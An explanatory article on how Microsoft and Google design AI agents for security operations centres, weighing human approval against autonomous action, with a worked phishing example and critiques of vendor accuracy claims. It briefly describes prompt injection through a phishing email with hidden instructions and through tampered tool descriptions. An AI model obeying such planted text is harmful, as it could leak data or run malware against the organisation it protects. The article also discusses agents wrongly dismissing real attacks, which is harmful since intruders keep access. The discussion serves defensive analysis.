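# Microsoft and Google on AI security agents: human approval or autonomous action

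## Security operations and the ways AI can take part

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that detects attacks on an organisation and responds to them. Its analysts monitor computers, accounts and networks, and most of the alerts they receive turn out to be harmless. Microsoft and Google both sell software for this work, which now includes AI agents. These are systems built on an AI model that choose and carry out a series of steps with software tools. An agent can investigate a possible attack by itself, and some can also cut a computer off the network or lock an account. How much an agent should be allowed to do without a person's approval depends a good deal on the task.

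### One email, from alert to repair

Suppose forty people at a company receive an email that appears to come from the IT department, with a link for renewing their passwords. One of them, who works in accounts, follows the link and types a password into a copy of the company's sign-in page. An hour later, someone abroad uses that password to sign in.

The SOC team can follow these events only through logs, the records that mail servers, sign-in services and computers keep of their own activity. A security information and event management system, or SIEM, gathers the logs in one place, compares them with rules and with a picture of normal activity, and raises an alert when something may be an attack. In this case, the foreign sign-in matches a rule. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, describes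 two ways such rules can fail: they can be too lax and miss real attacks, or too sensitive and produce so many false alarms that tired analysts overlook the alert that matters. The second failure is more common because teams prefer to collect too much. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

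The next step is triage, deciding whether an alert is a real threat and how urgent it is. An analyst might check whether the accounts employee is travelling. If so, the analyst closes the alert, usually for good. If not, an investigation starts. Microsoft's guide to phishing (the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant harmful software) describes the usual order of work. Responders use the unique identifier in the email's header to find everyone who received it. They then check whether each recipient opened the message, clicked the link or gave up a password. If a password may have leaked, they look for strange sign-ins, unusual mailbox activity and permissions granted to outside applications. In this case they find one victim and a new mailbox rule that forwards invoices to an outside address.

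Containment means limiting the attack. The team deletes the email from all forty mailboxes, blocks the sender and the fake website, disables the victim's account and ends any session the intruder still has open. Disabling the account locks out the employee as well as the intruder. The team then repairs the damage by setting a new password, adding a second sign-in check, removing the forwarding rule and perhaps improving the filter to catch similar emails. The boundaries between these stages are not sharp. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guidance of the US standards institute NIST, classes disabling a breached account as eradication, the step after containment.

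### Playbooks, copilots and agents

Software carried out parts of this response before language models were involved. A playbook is a fixed script that automates a response, and the platforms that run playbooks are called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). A playbook for the email might look up the link in a list of known malicious sites, delete the message from every mailbox if the link is on the list, and open a ticket for an analyst. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatic containment for jobs such as quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to an isolated network, provided that staff can also choose actions by hand.

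A script can handle only the cases its author foresaw. In *The Augmented Analyst*, Hubbard (2026), an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, observes that one unexpected input can break the whole workflow. A badly configured playbook can also flag ordinary behaviour as an attack and lock out legitimate users. For that reason, the Australian Signals Directorate considers these platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team and an established SIEM.

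A copilot is an AI assistant that answers, summarises and recommends, and leaves the action to a person. The analyst pastes in the email, asks what is suspicious about it, asks for a search that would find the other recipients, and runs the search. Between questions nothing happens. (Microsoft also uses Copilot as a brand name, including for products that contain agents, so the name on the box is a poor guide.)

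An agent starts from a goal and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Microsoft's *What is agentic AI in cybersecurity?* describes this as a loop of perceiving, reasoning, planning, acting and learning. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built during fourteen months of fieldwork in a university SOC. Given an alert about an outside internet address, the agent checks the address with reputation services, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, finds out which device held that machine's network address at the time, and looks up the device's owner. Each query depends on the answer to the previous one. A playbook could run the same queries if the sequence never varied, but an agent is useful when a lookup returns nothing or something odd and the investigation has to take another route.

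The same flexibility creates a weakness, because the agent also interprets text written by attackers, and an email it is investigating may be an attack on the agent itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions telling the agent that monitors the mailbox to download malware.

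### Four ways to divide the authority

In each case below, the AI has concluded from the same evidence that an intruder has the accounts employee's password. The obvious response is to disable the account.

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI only advises. It writes up the evidence and recommends disabling the account, and an analyst makes the decision and carries it out. The university agent works this way. Its tools can read but cannot change anything, so a run that goes wrong only wastes an investigation. The response has to wait until an analyst is free to read the report, check it and act, and the intruder goes on reading invoices in the meantime. An error in the advice does harm only if the analyst adopts it. In a study of 108 tickets, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts kept some or all of the agent's text in 91% of cases, but its verdict in only 67% and its recommended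 action in 69%. Part of the gap came from local knowledge. The analysts closed as benign fifteen alerts that the agent had left as uncertain, which concerned a kind of tunnelled traffic that is ordinary on a campus full of students' own devices. The analysts were experienced, chose which alerts to bring to the agent, and saw its reasoning before deciding. The figures are good evidence that they used their own judgement, but weak evidence that either they or the agent was right.

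If the AI also prepares the action, the analyst only has to press "approve", and the delay shrinks to the time the request waits for someone to look at it. This is human approval in the strict sense, meaning that a person must agree before the software carries out what the AI has proposed. The person still decides, but on a case the AI has framed, and a mistake can lock out an innocent employee or leave an intruder inside. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Read literally, that includes deleting a single email, so a busy SOC would generate a great many requests. The same guidance lists oversight fatigue and overreliance on AI among the risks. Either could lead an approver to agree to every request, in which case the approval step adds little besides delay.

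The AI can also act first and leave a person to undo the action if necessary. It disables the account within moments, and the analyst learns of it afterwards. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* presents the choice as a customer setting. Under full automation, the software acts at once on whatever it has judged malicious, while under semi-automation some actions wait for approval. Security staff can reverse an action if they need to, according to Microsoft's *Manage automated investigations*. Acting first avoids the wait for approval, but anyone affected by an error has to wait until somebody notices it. The harm depends on the action. An email wrongly removed can be returned to the mailbox, but an employee wrongly locked out loses a morning. If the account belongs to the payroll program and it is payday, restoring access the next day does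 not undo much of the harm. Some actions are difficult or impossible to reverse, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants human approval for destructive or irreversible recovery work such as restoring a system or rolling back data.

People can also decide in advance for a whole class of cases. They might let the AI disable the account of any ordinary employee whose password has clearly leaked, forbid it to touch administrators or payroll, and cap it at five accounts an hour. Within those limits the AI acts without anyone reviewing the case first, and auditors check the record later. Outside them it has to ask and wait for an answer. The limits restrict the damage any one mistake can do. They do less about repeated mistakes, since the AI may misread every employee on a business trip in the same way until the next audit. Much therefore depends on how well the limits are written. *AgentSOC*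 (2026), a proposed design for a SOC agent, ranks possible responses by how well they contain the attack, how much they disrupt the business and what they cost to carry out, which are at least the right factors to consider.

Both of these last arrangements involve autonomous action, meaning action without case-by-case approval. They are easy to combine, since an organisation can set limits, keep the ability to reverse actions and audit the results. Autonomous action is attractive because it is faster, but it can contain fewer attacks. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 with a person on every alert, but it contained 17 attacks, compared with 32.

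### Different rules for different steps

An organisation can give an agent different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, and match them to tasks according to complexity and risk. For the email, a sensible division might let the agent investigate freely, since searching logs alters nothing, and delete the message from forty mailboxes, subject to reversal, but require it to ask before disabling an account. Investigation still needs some care because the agent reads sensitive records. Banstola and colleagues ran their model on hardware inside the SOC so that names and internal addresses never left the university.

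Official advice does not fully settle which actions AI agents should take without human approval. In May 2026, the five countries' agencies jointly advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That same month, the Australian Signals Directorate described AI running several response playbooks in parallel at machine speed, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. The two positions are consistent only if some containment counts as low-risk, which is a judgement about the organisation as much as about the AI. Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that autonomy should grow only as confidence does, and that people should be able to review an AI's actions and reverse them where necessary. Microsoft and Google say they reserve high-impact actions for human approval, but the boundary varies with the product and the customer.

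Closing an alert as harmless is one of the most consequential actions an agent can take. It changes no mailbox or account, so sorting actions by what they change on a computer misses it. But closing an alert is still a decision, because nobody may ever look at that alert again. If the agent wrongly attributes an intruder's foreign sign-in to the user's holiday, the intruder keeps access to the mailbox. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype triage agent that is restricted to read-only actions as a safeguard, yet its whole output consists of decisions to escalate or close alerts.

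Approval rules tend not to cover attacks that an AI wrongly dismisses. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* states that a verdict of "No threats found" leaves no action waiting for approval, under either semi-automation or full automation. This is logical, since there is nothing to approve, but it means that an approval step only guards against an AI that reports attacks too readily.

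Canale measured the second danger in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. A language model that reviewed every alert closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks (31–44%) that the earlier software had detected. Canale then rebuilt the process with better detection and limits on what the model could close. The riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Under those rules, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded. The model left an open alert for each of the other 25, although it closed every alert for four attacks in a further set of simulations. The simulated company suffered far more attacks than a real one and kept unusually complete logs, so the percentages will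 not carry over to an actual SOC, but the design, in which the AI needs permission to close an alert, might.

The university SOC took a simpler approach and had an analyst sign every closing report. This is safe but slow, and people still have to read every alert, which is the work that buyers of these agents hope to avoid. Microsoft and Google therefore both have to decide which steps, including closing an alert, an AI may complete without a person.

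## Microsoft: from a chat assistant to agents that act

Microsoft announced Security Copilot in March 2023 as a chat assistant for security staff. In March 2025 it added eleven agents under the Security Copilot name, six of its own and five from partner companies. Microsoft said the agents would cut manual work while leaving the customer's team in control.

The case for agents starts with the workload. According to Microsoft's figures in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), 90% of the emails that employees report as phishing are harmless, and an analyst may need up to 30 minutes to establish that. At 30 minutes each, an analyst would check sixteen emails in an eight-hour day and find one or two attacks. Microsoft also estimates that administrators get to only about 60% of the alerts they are responsible for about leaks of sensitive data.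 More staff would help, but Scott Woodgate, a general manager at Microsoft Security, says in CRN's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools* that the company's partners cannot hire security professionals fast enough.

By July 2026, Microsoft's argument was also about speed. In Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, Hayete Gallot, who leads the company's security work, argues that AI lets attackers write exploits faster and run larger campaigns at lower cost, and that defences built for human opponents cannot keep up. Gallot proposes software that acts at machine speed while people remain "firmly in control". Microsoft's *Project Perception*, a product page from the same summer, puts the idea more briefly: "Agents carry the work; humans carry the judgment."

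The slogan holds only if work can be separated from judgement. It can be in some jobs, such as listing the computers that need a patch, which takes a lot of work and little judgement. But deciding whether an email is an attack is almost all judgement, and this was among the first jobs Microsoft gave to an agent.

### What the first agents do alone

An agent can't do anything until an administrator gives it an identity, which is an account in the customer's systems. Microsoft recommends creating a new identity for the agent. The customer can instead attach an existing user account, in which case the agent inherits all of that account's access. The administrator then assigns a role with permissions and chooses which types of alert the agent handles. To triage phishing, the agent needs permission to read emails and manage alerts. The permissions Microsoft lists don't include deleting messages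 or disabling accounts, so the agent should be unable to do either.

The administrator also controls when an agent runs. Microsoft lets customers start some agents by hand or set them to run at intervals, while the triage agent starts whenever a relevant alert appears. Many organisations grant powerful access for only a few hours at a time, but an agent that operates continuously under an ordinary user account cannot work that way, so Microsoft suggests giving the account a long expiry date. This gives the agent standing access, which is a good reason to limit what it can reach.

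At the 2025 preview, Microsoft divided the work between its six agents and the customer's staff roughly as follows.

| Agent | What it does alone | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing Triage | Judges emails that employees report and may close the case | Responding to real attacks |
| Alert Triage for Data Loss Prevention | Judges alerts about leaks of sensitive data and may close them | Handling the alerts that remain open |
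| Alert Triage for Insider Risk Management | Judges alerts about risky behaviour by staff and may close them | Handling the alerts that remain open |
| Vulnerability Remediation | Matches published vulnerabilities to available patches and prepares a patching group | Applying the patches |
| Conditional Access Optimization (then "Policy Drift") | Builds a change to the rules on who may sign in | Reviewing the change before acting on it |
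| Threat Intelligence Briefing | Researches and sends a weekly briefing | Acting on the briefing |

Microsoft's phishing triage agent can close some alerts on its own. When an employee reports an email, the agent reads the text, examines screenshots, opens links and attachments in a safe environment and searches the customer's security data for related activity. If it finds a real threat, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. If it decides the report is a false alarm, it labels the alert accordingly and closes it. If one of the forty people who received the fake password email had reported it, the agent could not have locked out the accounts employee, but it could have mistaken the report for a false alarm and closed it. The SOC would then have lost its best chance of learning about the attack early.

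The Vulnerability Remediation and Conditional Access Optimization agents have less authority. A patch can break a program the business relies on, and a badly written sign-in rule can lock out a whole department, so both agents prepare a change and leave the decision to a person. In 2025, Microsoft's agents could therefore change the status of an alert by themselves, but a person had to approve changes to computers and sign-in rules.

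Microsoft defended the arrangement by pointing out that staff could undo every action the six agents took. An analyst can reopen a closed alert, but that only helps if they have a reason to do so.

Analysts can check the agent's work because it tags every incident it handles, explains its verdict in plain language and shows the steps it took. An analyst who disagrees can change the verdict and, for emails, add a lesson for the agent to apply to later verdicts. Microsoft's example is a note that messages from a certain address come from the company's training vendor and are not phishing unless the link leads to malware. A careless lesson can cause the same mistake repeatedly, and an attacker able to add one could get past the agent, so administrators decide who may teach the agent and can remove lessons. In the 2025 preview, analysts could not see how the agent had interpreted a lesson. The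 later version shows them its interpretation before they save the lesson and checks for conflicts with earlier feedback.

By spring 2026 Microsoft had renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and was previewing it on several dozen types of cloud alert and three types of identity alert. One of the identity types covers suspicious mailbox rules, such as the one that forwarded the accounts employee's invoices. Analysts could not yet teach the agent about these new types.

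### The evidence for phishing triage

Citing early data, Microsoft reported in November 2025 that analysts working with the triage agent caught "up to 6.5x more malicious emails" than professional graders.

The comparison is between people who had the agent's help and people who didn't, so it is evidence about the agent as an adviser. The agent works alone when it closes a false alarm, and the figure has little bearing on how often it is wrong then. "Up to" also means that 6.5 is the best result, not the typical one. It is unclear from the ratio where the gain came from. Analysts who receive a sorted queue may simply reach more of the real attacks in the time they have, without being any better at recognising them. An agent that helps in this way would still be useful, but that is different from being able to dismiss emails safely without supervision.

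For that second use, a buyer would want to know what share of malicious emails the agent closes as harmless. That share cannot be calculated from Microsoft's ratio, and the model in Canale's simulation shows that it can be large even when a tool clears most of the false alarms. The research firm Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* reports good feedback from users of the phishing agent. This is some evidence in the agent's favor, but users would have difficulty noticing attacks that it had wrongly closed.

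### Perception: agents in teams

Microsoft announced Project Perception on 27 July 2026 and released it for general use on 17 November as Microsoft Perception. Where the 2025 agents each had one job, Perception coordinates several and passes findings between them. Microsoft describes Security Copilot as "AI that assists" and Perception as "AI that acts". (The contrast is with Copilot's chat interface. The triage agents that Microsoft launched under the Copilot name were already closing alerts.)

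The agents are labelled red, blue or green, colours that Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent publication about the company, traces to common security jargon. Red agents look for weaknesses as an attacker would. Blue agents triage alerts, investigate attacks and write new detection rules. Green agents repair the weaknesses. Software that Microsoft calls the harness assigns the work and enforces permissions. Customers start the agents by describing a goal in chat or choosing a "playbook", which is a plan for coordinating agents rather than the fixed script used in older products. A playbook can also start automatically, before any analyst has opened the alert.

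Agents carry out decisions through "actuators", Microsoft's word for the mechanisms that let an agent change a customer's systems instead of only recommending changes. The current product page gives containing a threat and hardening defences as examples. When Microsoft announced the system in July, Directions on Microsoft noted that officials had not explained how actuators would work.

It is also hard to tell how much the green agents do alone. Gallot wrote in July that they take corrective action. The current product page describes them in one passage as repairing and hardening systems and in another as recommending actions. In Microsoft's early demonstrations, which covered only web applications, Forrester found that a green agent could write a fix for vulnerable code and open a pull request, a proposed change that a developer would normally review before accepting, so in that case the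 agent prepared the repair and left the decision to a person.

*Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the November release made four blue agents and a Recon Agent generally available. A red agent handled reconnaissance in the demonstrations. The list includes no green agents, which have the clearest mandate within Perception to change a customer's systems.

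The blue agents mostly produce verdicts and advice. The Attack Investigation Agent follows evidence across devices, accounts, email and cloud services, including activity that raised no alert. It then reconstructs the timeline, works out what the intruder reached and, according to Microsoft (2026), recommends a response such as containing an account or isolating a device. In the case of the accounts employee's foreign sign-in, it should find the forwarding rule and advise the SOC to contain the account, but an analyst would still have to decide whether to do so. The Detection Authoring Agent turns threat intelligence into new rules for spotting attacks.

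The Triage Agent has changed the most. Microsoft says it can now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, whereas the 2025 version handled only emails that users reported. In a SOC with the 4,484 daily alerts that Mohsin and colleagues cite, that would be nearly 3,600 verdicts a day. The 80% figure measures how many alerts the agent can handle, not how often its verdicts are correct. In its November post, Microsoft emphasises verdicts that analysts can quickly review. If the agent also closes false alarms itself, as it did in the spring, it can now dismiss alerts across most of the queue.

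### Which actions need a signature

Microsoft made its strongest promise of human control during the preview, when the product page stated that "every high-impact action stays under human sign-off". The current page says that Perception asks for approval before "critical actions" and that customers approve "high-impact" ones. Neither page lists the actions that qualify. According to United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026), users can read an agent's reasoning, approve or reject its recommendations, suggest an alternative or stop the whole session. The same article says high-impact actions "can require" approval, which sounds more like a setting than a guarantee. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* advises customers to keep approval for anything that could alter protections or affect live systems.

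The promise also covers only Perception. Microsoft Defender, the product in which Perception's agents work, has for years taken some of the same actions without human approval. Its automated investigations do so when the customer chooses full automation. Another Defender feature, automatic attack disruption, combines signals from email, sign-ins and devices. When these signals indicate with high confidence that an attack is in progress, the feature can cut a device off from others on the network or disable a user's account without approval. Staff can reverse both actions.

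If the Attack Investigation Agent concludes that an intruder has the accounts employee's password, it recommends containing the account and a person decides, whereas attack disruption would lock the employee out before anyone in the SOC had read the alert. The action and its effect on the employee are much the same in both cases, so "high-impact" cannot simply describe what an action does, because human approval depends partly on which piece of Microsoft's software proposed the action.

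There is a reasonable argument for treating attack disruption and agents differently, because agents are less predictable. Attack disruption responds to particular patterns of attack, and Microsoft can test it against those patterns in advance. Forrester points out that an agent may take a different route each time it runs, and that when several agents work together, one agent's failure can cause others to fail. On this view, systems with more freedom in how they reach conclusions should have less freedom to act on them.

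Microsoft's newest protection does not fit that principle very well. Vulnerability shielding, which entered preview in November, covers the period between discovering a flaw and installing a patch. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) gives two reasons for the feature. October's monthly round of patches, the largest on record, covered 1,413 vulnerabilities, and attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, while organisations often take days or weeks to fix it. The feature is on by default. It uses AI to reason about current threats and the customer's own systems, picks the narrowest protection that should work, and applies it autonomously during an active attack.

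A year and a half earlier, the Vulnerability Remediation agent could not apply a patch. Shielding is less restricted, and Microsoft would probably argue that its measures are temporary and narrow, so a mistake does less harm than a bad patch would. That is plausible for a single server. But a control that blocks the wrong traffic to a busy database can stop a business from working until the control is lifted, and a customer who has never opened the settings has not consciously agreed to that risk.

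### What outside critics want to see

Most outside critics of Perception accept that Microsoft has built controls and ask whether they work. United Nations University's article credits the company with documenting approvals, permissions and agent identities, but says that performance, governance and cost were all unproven when the preview began in August. The high benchmark score Microsoft had advertised was for finding software vulnerabilities, which is a different task from ranking risks or repairing live systems without breaking them. The article urges customers to rehearse a realistic incident and test what happens when an agent is wrong, including whether they can roll back its changes.

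Deliberate manipulation is harder to rehearse. Agents often connect to outside tools through a standard called MCP, and they read a description of each tool to learn what it does. TechRepublic reports that Microsoft has warned that an attacker who tampers with such a description can steer an authorised agent into disclosing data or taking actions its owner never intended. Human approval offers limited protection, because the resulting requests look legitimate and come from a trusted agent, so an approver has little reason to refuse them. It would help more if approvers could see where the agent got its instructions, and both Forrester and TechRepublic recommend detailed records of what agents do.

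United Nations University also wanted a track record of how the controls behave when an agent is mistaken or an attacker has misled it. Microsoft had not published one in August, when the preview was only days old. The November announcement includes the 80% coverage figure and praise from Karsten Bode, a security architect at the German testing company TÜV SÜD, who says the Triage Agent gives analysts a helpful basis for faster decisions. Neither is an error rate, and Bode describes an agent whose work analysts go on to use, so his comment does not show how well it handles the alerts they never see.

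## Google Cloud: autonomic security operations and agents that investigate alerts

Google Cloud published a model for the highly automated SOC in 2021, two years before it offered a language model for this purpose. Iman Ghanizada, who led the company's security operations solutions, and Anton Chuvakin, a security advisor in the office of its chief information security officer, called the model autonomic security operations. In this model, people build and check automation. Google's newer agents could also take over part of that work.

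### The 2021 model

In *Autonomic Security Operations*, Ghanizada and Chuvakin wrote that threats and the systems that need protecting were growing faster than the supply of security staff. They therefore wanted to make a SOC ten times as effective without making it ten times as large, through four "pillars": people, process, technology and influence.

The people part of the model came from site reliability engineering, Google's method of running large computer systems, in which engineers split their time equally between operations and automation. The staff who write detection rules would also answer the alerts those rules raise, which would give them a reason to fix noisy rules. Process meant automating routine steps that took analysts minutes or hours, such as gathering background on an alert. Technology meant tools that cover every system and search logs quickly. Influence meant working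 with software developers to reduce weaknesses, so that the SOC received fewer alerts. The model was also a sales offer, which Ghanizada and Chuvakin (2021) launched in *Modernizing SOC ... Introducing Autonomic Security Operations* as a package of Google products, technical guidance and help from partners such as BT.

Most security teams distrust automation. Ghanizada and Chuvakin responded that automated processes leave a consistent record, which people can audit after the action to check that the processes worked as intended. They already expected automation to close some alerts after looking up more context, and to start some repairs. Their model has no specific step for approving each action. They warned that a faulty automated response could take down the systems a business runs on, and they expected the most capable attackers to continue to require human experts working at human speed.

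Chuvakin and Ghanizada (2022), in *Achieving Autonomic Security Operations*, define a SOC as autonomic when its capacity grows on demand, and faster than the threats and systems it has to cover. According to the launch post on the website of Chronicle, Google's SIEM, "autonomic" does not mean "without people" or "fully automated", which everyone involved considered impossible.

They also gave advice about automated responses, citing a case in which automation at a large technology company deleted many production systems. Software may block a machine that looks malicious without checking whether the business depends on it, so they suggested an explicit list of machines that automation is allowed to block. Playbooks for rare attacks need to be tested in simulations, because real cases are too infrequent to reveal the faults. But the article ends with a five-stage progression from site reliability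 engineering, which goes from manual work to "autonomous systems that need no human intervention". Chuvakin and Ghanizada acknowledged that not all of it obviously related to a SOC.

### Chuvakin on the SOC without people

In March 2021, four months before the launch, Chuvakin argued on the personal blog Anton on Security that removing everyone from a SOC was neither possible nor wise. Chuvakin reasoned that attackers are creative, so defenders need creative people to hunt for them, and that automation often works from poor data with logic too simple for the systems around it. Automation should therefore take over tasks from analysts without replacing them.

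Chuvakin then questioned this argument, asking whether the advice would still hold in 2025, 2030 or 2035 if attackers had a machine that produced reliable exploits for unknown flaws, or if they were adopting automation faster than defenders and pulling further ahead. Chuvakin used chess to challenge the comfortable answer that people and machines work best together. After computers beat the best human players in 1997, teams of a human and a computer looked very promising for years, but then neural networks improved until the human partner had nothing to add. Chuvakin accepted the reply that chess is mathematically solvable and security is not, but only for "today", and ended the post with a "worm of doubt".

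There is another difference between the two. A chess program sees the whole board, while a SOC agent sees only what the organisation has recorded. Chuvakin, in *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, a later post that its author calls a rant, puts this first among three reasons why people will remain. Crucial knowledge often exists only in someone's head, like the university analysts' knowledge of what traffic was normal on their campus. Attackers also adapt, and company data is often bad. (Chuvakin's example is an inventory of computers last updated in 2008.)

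These reasons could weaken with time. An organisation can write down what its staff know and clean up its inventory, and Chuvakin makes no promises about whether attackers will outwit machines in the long term. The reasons support having people in the SOC, but not necessarily having a person approve each action. For example, an analyst can contribute local knowledge before an alert arrives by writing it into a playbook.

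In *The Return of the Baby ASO* (2025), Chuvakin wrote that AI helps a SOC but does not "fix it", and that the autonomic model remained out of reach for many organisations. New tools change little if people and processes stay the same.

Chuvakin's more recent writing is bolder about automation, according to *Prepare Your SOC for AI*, a practitioner's August 2026 post on lopes.id. Chuvakin now holds that triage exists only because people cannot keep up with the volume of alerts, so agents could make it unnecessary by investigating every one. Chuvakin also proposes blind review, in which a person judges the evidence before seeing the agent's verdict. Blind review makes investigation by agents a good deal safer because it reduces the risk that people rely too much on the agent.

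None of these blog posts is Google policy, although Chuvakin still seems to work at Google. The company's community forum labelled Chuvakin as staff in February 2026, on a post about the podcast episode *EP261 No More Aspiration* (Chuvakin, 2026). Google's official position matches the blog posts at least on replacing analysts. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* says that agents will not replace them.

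### From assistants to agents

Google first offered its language models to the SOC as assistants for analysts. In April 2023 the company announced Sec-PaLM, a version of its PaLM model tuned for security. An early use was explaining what suspicious code does. Google later moved its security assistants to its Gemini models and sold them as Gemini in Security. Analysts could use them to search logs in plain English or summarize a case.

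In April 2025, Google Cloud announced an agent that would investigate alerts by itself and give a verdict, with a record of its evidence and reasoning. The agent entered public preview that November and was generally available by April 2026, when Google previewed three more. In *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps*, Mitchell (2026) interviewed Jon Ramsey, who runs Google Cloud's security business, about the new agents. The Third-party Context Agent fetches details such as an account's last login time and location from other companies' software, which could help settle whether the accounts employee with the foreign sign-in is travelling. The Threat Hunting agent uses intelligence about a new threat to run a series of searches through a customer's logs for signs that the threat is already there.

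The Detection Engineering agent has more freedom. It checks whether a customer's rules would catch a new threat, writes new ones to fill any gaps, installs them and tests them on synthetic logs. Ramsey says this takes 30 minutes, compared with one to three days for a person. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) describes a trial on Google's own rules. The agent simulated an attack that had spread through Axios, a popular JavaScript package. The rules caught the middle of the attack but missed the entry point and the final connection to the attackers' servers. Google then wrote rules for the two gaps.

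Synthetic logs are good for finding gaps like these. They are weaker evidence about how often a rule raises false alarms, because a simulated attack may contain little of the ordinary activity that sets off a bad rule.

### One investigation, from evidence to verdict

Suppose the alert about the accounts employee's sign-in reaches Google's Triage and Investigation agent. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent waits five minutes by default so that related events can arrive. It then reads the alert's details and looks for clear signs that the activity is harmless. If it classifies the alert as low risk, the investigation ends.

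Otherwise, the agent gathers several kinds of evidence at once. It checks the foreign internet address against Google's threat intelligence, finds when that address first appeared in the company's records, searches for suspicious network traffic and reads the case's priority and tags. If the alert involved a program running on a computer, the agent would also work out which process had started which. The agent then looks for gaps in its findings and plans further searches. For example, a search of the mailbox's activity might reveal the rule that forwards invoices to an outside address.

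The agent finishes with a verdict of "true positive" or "false positive", a confidence level, an explanation and suggestions for further investigation. Analysts can inspect each step on a timeline. *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* (WendyWillner, 2025), written for Google when the public preview opened, defines a true positive as an alert that warrants further review and action by a person, and a false positive as one without substantial evidence to support more review. The agent might therefore mark a sign-in alert "false positive" because the sign-in was innocent, or because the logs showing that it was malicious were missing.

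The agent has a usage limit and no queue, so it does not automatically analyse alerts beyond the limit. The practitioner at lopes.id ran it across the organisation's playbooks for about a month, found that it used far more of the paid allowance than expected, and moved it to a later stage, after cheaper checks. The practitioner also argues that someone always has to decide how deeply to investigate each alert, and that this decision is triage, even if it is now made in a settings file. This is a fair objection to Chuvakin's prediction that triage will disappear.

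### Who closes the alert

Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* leaves closing alerts to analysts and to the logic of the customer's playbooks. The agent's verdict does not by itself close the alert or lock the employee's account, but a playbook can base its next step on it. In an example from Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, the playbook closes the alert if the agent returns a false positive with high confidence. If the agent's confidence is low or medium, an analyst takes a second look. If the agent returns a true positive, the playbook goes on to remediation steps such as isolating the computer or blocking the user.

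Microsoft's triage agent closes false alarms itself. Google's design at least lets the customer read and change the rule for closing an alert. But in Google's example, closing an alert requires high confidence, much like the threshold in Canale's simulation, while acting on a true positive requires no confidence test or approval step. A customer could add either, or could check the computer against the kind of list that Chuvakin and Ghanizada recommended in 2022.

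Ramsey and Chakravarty promise that combining agents with fixed playbooks keeps analysts "in absolute control of critical, high-impact actions". In Google's example, that control comes from designing the playbook in advance, and the accounts employee could be locked out before anyone in the SOC had seen the case. This is a real form of control, because the playbook can take only the actions its author included, but "absolute" is a strong word for it, especially if the analyst on duty did not write the playbook.

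### Five million alerts, and what the figure leaves out

Google said in April 2026 that the triage agent had processed more than 5 million alerts in the past year and cut a typical 30-minute manual analysis to 60 seconds (SiliconANGLE, 2026). WendyWillner's November 2025 post gave a total of only "hundreds of thousands", so most of the 5 million must have come in the five months after the public preview opened.

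Saving 29 minutes on each of 5 million alerts would total about 2.4 million hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 1,200 people. SOCs would probably never have spent most of those hours. WendyWillner points out that many of these alerts might otherwise have gone untriaged, and for those the benefit is being investigated at all. The 60-second figure also excludes the default five-minute wait, so under standard settings a verdict arrives about six minutes after the alert.

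Neither figure measures accuracy. TechInformed observed that Google's June announcement gave no false-positive rates, no range of results across customers and no detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval. The announcement also gave no rate of missed attacks.

Google compares the agent's verdicts with those of human experts, a measure it calls "verdict alignment", but WendyWillner gives no result. Even a high score could be misleading, because if one alert in a hundred is a real attack, an agent that dismissed all hundred would agree with the experts 99% of the time. As with Microsoft's agent, the useful number is the share of real attacks that it dismisses.

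The agent's dashboards don't show that number either. Google Cloud's *Monitor Triage and Investigation Agent (TIN) performance with dashboards* lists verdicts, time saved and usage. To estimate missed attacks, a SOC would have to re-examine a sample of closed alerts, preferably by blind review. Ramsey told Mitchell that the team spent a quarter of its time on the triage agent writing code and the rest improving the agent's quality. This suggests that Google takes accuracy seriously and has measurements it could publish.

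### From "assisted" to "autonomous"

Google's statements about human control are not entirely consistent. Google Cloud's page on the agentic SOC describes a shift from "assisted" products, such as chatbots, to "autonomous" ones that carry out whole workflows, while keeping "the human in the loop for final decision-making and oversight". But in April 2026 Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, said the company had already moved from human-in-the-loop defence to a strategy led by AI and overseen by people, according to TechRadar's *An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans*.

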